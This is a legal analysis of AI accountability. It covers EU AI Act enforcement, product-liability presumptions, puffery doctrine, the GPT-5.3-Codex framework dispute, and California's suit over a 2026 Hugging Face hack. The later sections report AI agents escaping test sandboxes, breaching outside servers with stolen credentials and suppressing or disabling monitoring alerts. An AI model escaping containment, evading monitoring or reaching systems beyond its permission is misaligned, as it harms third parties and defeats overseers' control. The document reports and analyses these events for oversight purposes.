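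Two EU laws shift parts of the burden of proof, although the EU does not make developers get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's evidence and check it, and a new Product Liability Directive helps injured people who sue.

### What a provider must document

Under the AI Act, a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market is a "provider". Every provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, in case the Commission's AI Office asks for it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale. The risks must also significantly affect the EU market, through the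 models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health and security.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the model keeps its classification unless the provider persuades the Commission.

Providers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. A fault that makes a chatbot give dangerous dosing advice might be a systemic risk if hundreds of millions of people consult the chatbot, because the definition mentions public health and, unlike California's, sets no minimum number of deaths in a single incident. Dangerous advice to one user is not a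 systemic risk. A provider could also reply that the risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, and that weaker chatbots give bad medical advice too.

Much of the detail is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. In the safety and security chapter, signatories commit to sending the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they release a model, though a company acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to fifteen business days later.

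In this report the developer must justify its conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable, state the safety margin it allowed, and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might write that its model cannot take a novice through the hard steps of making a pathogen, but that this would stop being true if users could connect the model to specialist design software. The AI Office then knows what would prove the developer wrong, which it would not learn from the words "safe for general release". The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request, so that an official can see what the testers counted as a refusal.

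Signatories must normally bring in independent external evaluators as well. There are two exceptions: the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or the signatory searched for a qualified evaluator but found none. How often companies can use the second exception depends on who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents an AI Office workshop on that question.

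The Model Report is much closer to a safety case than a typical system card is, but signatories publish only a summary of it, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. An injured user may therefore never learn what the report contains, even though the Commission can hold the developer to it.

### Requests, tests and fines

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's powers over providers escalate in steps. First, under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission can require the documentation that the Act makes providers keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. A provider may answer through its lawyers but remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

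If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or have the Commission appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, without first showing that the documents are inadequate. For either purpose, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The AI Office could therefore rerun the developer's pathogen tests with better prompts and compare the results. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no equivalent power. The Commission can require new safeguards if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

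The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request, supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model. In each case it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It therefore still has to justify a fine, but a provider cannot defeat the case simply by withholding its records, because that is also an infringement.

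Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it a chance to be heard. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For other measures, the Act applies the procedural rules for EU product inspections, which require the authority to state its exact grounds and, except in urgent cases, give the provider at least ten working days to reply.

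The user and the clinic have no comparable role in the procedure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool that lets anyone report a provider whose AI systems the AI Office supervises, and a separate channel for companies that build on someone else's model. A clinic that had built its own assistant on the developer's model could use the second channel. Its complaint might start an inquiry, but the Act would not entitle the clinic to the developer's answers or to compensation.

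### The first four months of enforcement

The European Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission had said that informal "compliance dialogues" would remain its first choice and that it might use its formal powers where those were not enough.

The AI Office soon sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and notes that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. More than 30 companies received requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that the questions covered how providers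 secure their models, whether they allow outside testing and how they monitor models after release. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could even recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, described this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic more closely. In July, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents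 there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month, according to Bloomberg (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

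Within four months, a regulator rejected what two companies had volunteered and demanded better answers, which is quick compared with litigation. But outsiders cannot tell whether the answers were any good, and the Commission still relies heavily on what companies choose to report. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The duty to report already applied in May, although the power to fine did not. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups complain to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results, which seems sensible given the size of the evaluation unit.

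The EU's AI Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Commission holds that a provider's duties run from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. That reading better fits the law's purpose, since a model that hacks a stranger's server does the same damage before release as after, but the wording of the exemption favours a narrower reading. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

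### Demonstrating compliance and presuming it

The law treats a provider that follows the Code differently from one that follows a harmonised standard, even if both run identical tests. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Under Article 55(2), which activeMind.legal reproduces, providers of systemic-risk models may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until such a standard is available. A provider that complies with the standard will get "the presumption of conformity" for the duties it covers.

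Suppose the AI Office doubts that a developer tested its model's hacking ability thoroughly. If the developer followed the Code, it can offer its Model Report as evidence, and the AI Office will probably give the report some weight. But the AI Office doesn't have to assume anything in the developer's favour, and the Code expressly states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. If the developer followed a harmonised standard for such tests, the AI Office must assume that the developer met its duty, and needs evidence to show otherwise.

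The presumption covers only the legal duties that the standard addresses. Following a standard on testing for hacking ability would not help a developer that reported an incident late. Nor would it establish that the model is safe, because the presumption is only that the developer met a legal duty.

Signing the Code brings other benefits. The Commission must consider a provider's commitments under the Code when setting a fine. A company that follows neither the Code nor a standard has to show that its own method is an adequate alternative.

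### Standards that the public cannot freely read

Standards bodies usually sell their standards and claim copyright in them. A watchdog challenging a developer's compliance with a standard might therefore have to pay to read it. The Court of Justice has dealt with this problem in two cases, one about cigarettes and one mostly about toys.

In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, decided in 2022), a Dutch foundation against youth smoking asked the authorities to take filter cigarettes off the market. EU law allows a cigarette to emit at most 10 milligrams of tar, and laboratories must measure this by methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which charges for copies. In the ISO test, a machine smokes the cigarette with the tiny holes in its filter open, so air dilutes the smoke. Smokers cover many of these holes with their fingers and lips. When a Dutch public-health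 institute measured cigarettes with the holes covered, nearly all of them far exceeded the limits.

The Court held that EU law could refer to the ISO methods without reprinting them. However, a standard that legislation makes compulsory binds the general public only if the EU has published it in its Official Journal, and the EU had not published the ISO methods there. The methods could still bind the manufacturers, which had access to the official text through their national standards bodies. The French version of the judgment uses *opposable* for this binding effect, so the methods could be opposable to the manufacturers but not to the public. The Court left the Dutch judges to decide what this meant for the foundation's request.

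In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on detecting nickel released from coated items. The Commission refused, citing the standards body's copyright. The Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, including the presumption of conformity, and that an overriding public interest required disclosure. Following such a standard is formally voluntary, but a company that doesn't may find it laborious to prove compliance another way, and people need to be able to check whether a product meets the rules. The judgment concerned access on request and did not order the Commission to post every standard online. It also left open whether standards can have copyright at all.

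Suppose a future AI standard tests a chatbot's safeguards with single questions, although most of the dangerous answers come up in long conversations. A watchdog complains to the AI Office, and the developer replies that its model passed. The watchdog could ask for the standard under *Public.Resource.Org* and find the flaw. It could also cite the cigarette case to argue that an unpublished test cannot bind it. That argument is weaker, because the law made the ISO methods compulsory, whereas an AI standard would be voluntary. The watchdog would probably do better to accept that the presumption exists and rebut it with a few hundred long conversations. The developer could hardly object that the standard was unpublished, because it would have bought a copy and relied on it.

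### What the Product Liability Directive lets an injured person demand

To recover the cost of her hospital bill, the user has to go to court. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, gives her some new legal tools there if the chatbot reached the market after 8 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product, a point that the families suing OpenAI in California still have to establish. A manufacturer must pay for the damage that a defective product causes even if the manufacturer was not careless, and it cannot exclude this liability by contract.

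Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless they use it exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work at all. The clinic cannot recover the price of the software. A directive takes effect through national legislation, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline for adopting it cannot simply enforce the directive itself against a private company.

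A developer may object that the directive covers products, and that bad advice is information. In *Krone* (C-65/20, 2021), a reader suffered a toxic reaction after following a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. The user would answer that her complaint is about software whose safeguards failed. Her argument seems better, but no court has yet had the chance to rule on it under the new directive.

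EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* records that the EU revised the old directive partly because injured people struggled to gather evidence about complex technology. Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the defendant would otherwise hand over raw logs. The defendant can get evidence from the claimant in a similar way, so the user may have to hand over her other conversations with the chatbot.

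Article 10 keeps the ordinary burden of proof on the claimant, who must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. It then lists when the court presumes some of these.

| Circumstance | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered | The product was defective |
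| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The product was defective |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving her case, for example because the technology is complex, but shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

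The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions, and some will seldom help a chatbot user. The Code is voluntary, so departing from it does not breach a mandatory requirement. Failing to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk might, but the developer would argue that those duties exist to prevent large-scale harm, not one person's overdose. And a fluent, confident, wrong answer about medicines is hardly an obvious malfunction like a bottle exploding on a table.

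The value of the last presumption will vary by country. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so a claimant there gains a lot if "likely" is enough. A claimant in Ireland may gain very little, because civil claimants there already have to show only that a fact is more likely than not.

### A developer that withholds its test records

Suppose the user lives in Germany and the developer released its chatbot in March 2027. She asked it whether she could take a painkiller with her blood thinner, and after a long conversation it told her that a high dose was fine. She took the dose and went to hospital that night with internal bleeding. She has a transcript of the conversation, her medical records and the system card page that reports dangerous dosing advice in 3 of 1,000 long test conversations.

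That should be enough to make her claim plausible. She asks for the source code, the full logs of the dosing tests and any earlier complaints about dosing. The court orders the developer to produce the logs and complaints for the version she used. It denies her request for the source code because her expert does not need it. Because the logs show how testers got past the safeguards, the court lets only the lawyers and experts read them.

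The developer sends a four-page summary but withholds the logs, saying they are trade secrets. This is a poor excuse, since the court has already restricted who can see the logs. The court therefore presumes that the chatbot was defective, and the user no longer has to show which safeguard failed or why.

She still has to connect the defect to the bleeding. Her doctor testifies that bleeding is typical of this combination of medicines, so she asks the court to presume causation too. The developer replies that this presumption applies only where it "has been established" that a product is defective, and that the court has only presumed the defect. The directive does not define "established", so the objection is arguable. If it succeeds, she can still try to prove causation without the presumption, using the time of the conversation, what she took afterwards and the hospital's blood tests.

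The developer has to rebut the presumptions or pay. It could show that she had taken a third medicine that explains the bleeding. It could also still produce the logs, if German procedure allows it, and argue that the chatbot was as safe as people were entitled to expect. The directive offers a further defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that is hard to argue given the developer's own system card. If no defence succeeds, she wins even though nobody has established how the chatbot came to give the answer.

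Manufacturers can fairly complain that a court might make them pay for harm they did not cause. The plausibility test and the right of rebuttal reduce that risk, and a defendant that discloses what the court orders never faces the presumption triggered by withholding evidence.

The directive could help the user much less if the developer, instead of hiding the dosing tests, had never run them or had deleted the logs before the dispute began. Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the user would need to rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases or on a national rule on destroyed evidence.

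### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The clinic might have hoped for more from the AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal the Commission put forward in September 2022. It would have applied to fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals, including claims for discrimination or purely financial loss where national law allowed them. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, the court would also have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the system's output.

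In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The dispute over reviving it resumed in autumn 2026. The case for revival is that the Product Liability Directive does not cover the clinic or, for example, a job applicant rejected by a biased system, and that national fault rules help them very unevenly. The case against revival is that companies have only just adapted to the AI Act and courts have not yet tested the Product Liability Directive's presumptions.

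Both sides may overrate the 2022 proposal. It tied disclosure to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A general chatbot is not on that list merely because it is powerful, so reviving the proposal unchanged might do little for the clinic.

### Compliance as a shield

If breaking a safety rule can help a claimant, developers reasonably ask why following one should not protect them. Under California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, the Attorney General would license private organisations to set standards for AI and certify models that met them. Certification would give a developer protection if someone later sued it over an injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

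Supporters argued that expert private bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature, and that developers would submit to close inspection in return for legal certainty. Critics replied that competing certifiers might attract business by being lenient, a problem that Gujarat's pollution auditors had. They also feared that certification would block the lawsuits that reveal internal records. The injured user could also object that a decision she had no part in would count against her.

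These objections are stronger against a complete defence, which would let the developer win by showing its certificate, whatever is in the logs, the emails and page forty. A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care is easier to justify, because the user could still win by proving, for example, that the developer kept the failed dosing tests from the certifier. She would need discovery to prove that, so the presumption would have to leave discovery intact.

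Existing law protects developers less than either version would. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, which a jury may find insufficient. The Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider the relevant safety requirements when they decide whether a product is defective, but it excuses a manufacturer only if the defect is "due to compliance" with the law. A developer could use that exemption if a statute had required it to build the chatbot in the way that caused the harm, but not merely because the chatbot had passed every required test.

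American law does give the makers of some medical devices strong protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery, and the Supreme Court held that federal law barred his claims over its design and labelling. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a type of review that took 1,200 hours on average. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker that reached the market after a much lighter review, which averaged 20 hours and checked whether the device was substantially equivalent to an older one. Both rulings interpret one statute, and the *Riegel* result was harsh on the patient. But they offer a sensible way to judge proposals like SB 813, by asking how closely someone other than the developer has examined a model before the law bars claims over it.

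## Can a safety claim be shown to be false?

Examining a model closely helps an outsider only if the developer has made a claim that the results could contradict. An attorney general needs a false statement to penalise, an auditor needs a claim to check, and an injured user's lawyer or an EU official needs a claim to dispute. American courts have long sorted companies' statements by how definite they are, mostly in disputes over advertisements and share prices, and are now applying the same categories to AI.

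### Fact, opinion and puffery

A statement of fact is one that evidence can show to be true or false. If a system card reports dangerous dosing advice in 3 of 1,000 long conversations but the logs contain 30 such conversations, the statement is false.

Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, and a company is not liable for it even if it is baseless. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a federal appeals court treated the slogan "Less is More", used to advertise a slow-growing grass, as puffery. It treated "50% Less Mowing" as a factual claim because it was specific and measurable and the seller based it on tests. A rival could attack that claim by showing that the tests were unreliable or did not support the figure. An AI developer's statement that "we take safety seriously" resembles the slogan, while "our safeguards block 98 per cent of dangerous requests"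 resembles the mowing claim.

Opinions are harder to classify. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents for a share offering, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. The speaker may still be liable if they did not hold the opinion, if the statement contains a false fact, or if they left out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. The Court's example was a company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. "We believe the model is safe for general release" could mislead readers in the same way if nobody had tested the model in long conversations. But the Court warned that such omissions are hard to plead, since an investor must identify particular facts that the company left out. Outsiders would struggle to do this for a safety claim because they seldom know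 what a developer's safety team didn't do.

The category can also depend on where the claim appears. "Safe for general release" is probably puffery on a billboard, but when it follows forty pages of test results in a system card, a clinic could reasonably take it to mean that the tests support that conclusion. The developer would answer that it was giving a professional judgement, and the clinic would then have to find the facts the developer left out.

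### Rulings on claims about AI

Most of the recent rulings come from lawsuits by investors. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) counts 15 new AI-related securities suits in 2024, up from seven in 2023, and another 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. Judges have decided many of these disputes on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, the judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would be a violation. A claim that survives may still fail later, because the investors have not yet had to prove those facts.

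In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan ruled on investors' claims that General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise, had exaggerated how ready their cars were for a paying taxi service. One of Cruise's cars had struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her down the street. The judge dismissed the claims over "fully driverless" and similar plain-English phrases, but let the investors keep disputing the truth of statements about "Level 4 autonomy". Both kinds of phrase described a car that needs no human driver, but "Level 4" refers to criteria from the Society of Automotive Engineers, and the judge found it difficult to decide so early in the case whether the cars met them.

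GitLab, which builds AI into tools for software developers, did better in a federal court in California that August. It had qualified its claims with "we believe", "we think" and "we feel", and the judge treated these phrases as signs of corporate optimism, which can't be verified. But the suit had other weaknesses, so "we believe" protects a company less than the result suggests. Some of the statements were about the future, and three former employees who described gaps in performance had not named any feature that fell short. Investors who knew which tests GitLab had skipped might have had a stronger case under *Omnicare*.

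In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over Tesla's driving software, partly because of how Elon Musk had worded his claims. He had said that the software still needed "a fully attentive driver" and that people could drive more safely with its help, not that it drove more safely than people do. The court also thought that Tesla's warnings about complex and changing technology made fraud a less likely reason for its missed timelines. A developer whose system card is full of caveats could use the same defence against a charge of fraud, which requires proof of a guilty state of mind. The caveats would help it less under consumer-protection laws that do not require such proof.

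The clearest defeat for a company's AI claims came in Delaware, where Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the state's business court, granted partial summary judgment in a fraud case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026). A judge grants summary judgment when the evidence leaves no real dispute for a trial to settle, so the ruling goes well beyond allowing a claim to proceed. It indicates that a company that attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a functioning product can be liable for fraud and cannot excuse the claim as hype. But whether a working product exists is about as definite as a question about AI can be, and much more definite than whether the product is safe enough.

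Pao and colleagues, who are lawyers at the firm Cooley, conclude that using technical terms increases a company's legal risk. They expect some companies to describe their products less precisely as a result, a trend they call unfortunate. They are probably right about the early stages of a lawsuit. A company that made a vague claim may get out of the lawsuit in months, while one that made a precise claim may spend years handing over documents. But if the precise company's cars met the Level 4 criteria, it could prove that and win, and its customers would have learned something useful from the claim.

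AI developers also use technical terms, rating their models "high" or "critical" for particular dangers and attaching safeguards to each rating. Unlike with "Level 4", the developer usually writes the definitions. A dispute in February 2026 showed how much this can matter.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

That month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that OpenAI was in effect classifying the model as capable enough to help cause significant harm, especially if someone automated its use or ran it at scale.

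OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. They are meant to stop a model from pursuing its own aims, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities, which is a different danger from a criminal asking the model for help. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

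OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the card, the extra safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy.

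The Midas Project reads the rule as having one condition, which OpenAI itself announced that the model had met, so an investigator would only have to find out whether the safeguards were in place. This is the more natural reading of the rule as Nolan describes it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that he had read the relevant documents and that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI called the rule ambiguous, which also helps its critics, since it implies that a reasonable reader could understand the rule as they do.

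OpenAI's reading adds a second condition, which makes some practical sense. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software but loses track of its work after twenty minutes is dangerous mainly when a human attacker uses it, and safeguards against the model's own scheming would do little to prevent that. Those safeguards would matter a great deal if the same model could work alone for days. So this reading may well be what OpenAI originally meant, as it says.

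This reading makes the promise very hard to enforce. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. To prove a violation, California's Attorney General would probably have to show that the model had an ability that OpenAI could not measure directly.

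The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not definitively prove the ability was absent, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason for doubt, but it isn't conclusive, because the earlier model could have beaten its rivals and still fallen short of the level OpenAI had in mind. The Midas Project also assumes that OpenAI has to prove its case, but the burden of proof would normally lie with the state.

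No court has decided how to read an ambiguous safety framework. If the framework were a contract, a judge who could not resolve an ambiguous term in other ways might interpret that term against the company that wrote it. OpenAI could answer that courts usually hesitate to impose penalties under unclear rules, because people deserve fair warning of what the law requires. That answer is weaker here because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have rewritten it. The Midas Project similarly argues that OpenAI should have made any clarification before the release.

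If OpenAI had published a revised framework containing the words "in conjunction with" a month earlier, as SB 53 allows, there would be little to dispute. The legal question may therefore be whether the passage in the system card explained the old rule or replaced it. OpenAI's good faith might protect its statement that it had complied, but not a failure to comply.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of developers. His group could allege a specific violation because the framework tied a named rating to particular safeguards.

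### The Hugging Face attack

California's first major lawsuit over a frontier developer's safety assurances concerns the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. AI agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models carried out the attack. An agent is an AI system that performs a task in many steps without a person directing each one.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved coordinated action by hundreds of agents. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 1,200 agents took part in a message board. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026)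 reports that the July incident involved about 700 agents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". It has said that its AI used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers.

The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or leaves out some safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. This can be reasonable, because testers need to see a model without its filters to learn the worst it can do. But the public's protection during a test then depends on how well the test environment contains the model and how well people monitor it, and the lawsuit is about what OpenAI said about both.

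### Assurances that California calls misleading

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight and monitored its models robustly. OpenAI also allegedly said that it tested the models in "sandboxes", isolated computing environments strong enough to keep them from breaking out and doing damage. But according to the state, OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

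The complaint's introduction paraphrases these assurances, but whether they were false will depend on their exact wording. "We test our models in sandboxes" could be true even though some models escaped. "Our sandboxes prevent models from reaching outside systems" would be false once a model reached one, though OpenAI could say that it was describing a design, not guaranteeing the result. Similarly, a bank's statement that it keeps its customers' gold in a locked vault is false if the door is unlocked, but a burglary alone does not make it false. The state's case on the sandboxes will be strongest if it can show that OpenAI knew of a way out before the attack and continued to describe the environment as secure.

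The assurance about monitoring looks easier to disprove. According to the state, OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. That is hard to reconcile with constant oversight. The state also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. Either would help the state's case, because missing the signs would mean that OpenAI's monitoring was worse than it claimed, and ignoring them would mean that it knew its claims were doubtful.

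Other evidence in the complaint needs more care. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number suggests that the July attack was not a freak event, but it doesn't show how serious each loss was or whether it came before or after a particular assurance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This may show that the monitoring was weak all along, but it does not by itself show that OpenAI knew this in June.

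OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. "We take misalignment seriously," he wrote. The first point could help OpenAI show that its testing was no more careless than its rivals'. But it is a poor answer to the charge of deception, because a company that knows no one in its industry has solved a problem has more reason not to suggest that it has. The later improvements do not affect whether earlier statements were true.

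As of the filing, no court had ruled on the allegations. The state and OpenAI also disagree about how fully the company answered the state's subpoenas.

### The legal basis, and the absence of SB 53

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a provision on public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove that a practice is fraudulent under this law, the state must show only that the public was likely to be deceived. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on its words.

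According to EconoTimes, California is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation. That is far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but a case under the older law can involve hundreds of thousands of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a violation and set the penalty at $1,250 each. If California proves that OpenAI's assurances were deceptive, the court will have to decide whether to count violations by web page, by reader or in some other way.

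A public nuisance is an unreasonable and substantial interference with a right the public shares, such as a factory that fouls a town's air. The state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. It could win on nuisance without proving that anything OpenAI published was false. California's courts have been fairly receptive to ambitious nuisance claims. In 2017 an appeals court upheld much of a judgment against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2021, when it refused to apply nuisance law to opioid marketing. OpenAI's case resembles the factory example in one respect, because the alleged danger comes from its own operations and not from how customers used a product.

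The caption does not mention SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, after the attack, the state said the incident did not meet the act's reporting threshold. OpenAI therefore had no duty under the act to report the attack. That doesn't fully explain why a suit about misleading assurances was brought under other law, since the act's ban on false statements applies whether or not an incident has occurred.

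The likelier reasons are the difficulty of proving a violation of SB 53 and the limits of its remedy. The state would have to show that the assurances concerned catastrophic risk. It could argue this because the act's definition includes a model's escape from its developer's control, but the harm to Hugging Face was nowhere near the required scale. OpenAI could also invoke the good-faith exception. Bonta is mainly asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, and a penalty under SB 53 would do neither.

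SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. A business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another law. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, though that duty would not apply if the policies turn out to be purely internal.

Other states may bring similar claims. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of attorneys general has demanded information from OpenAI about the attack and says the company may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

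### Florida's case against the advertising

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Highlands County on 1 June, five and a half months before California sued OpenAI. The suit is mostly about what OpenAI told ordinary customers. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is just the words "Not so", in reply to OpenAI's web page for parents. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants damages, court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

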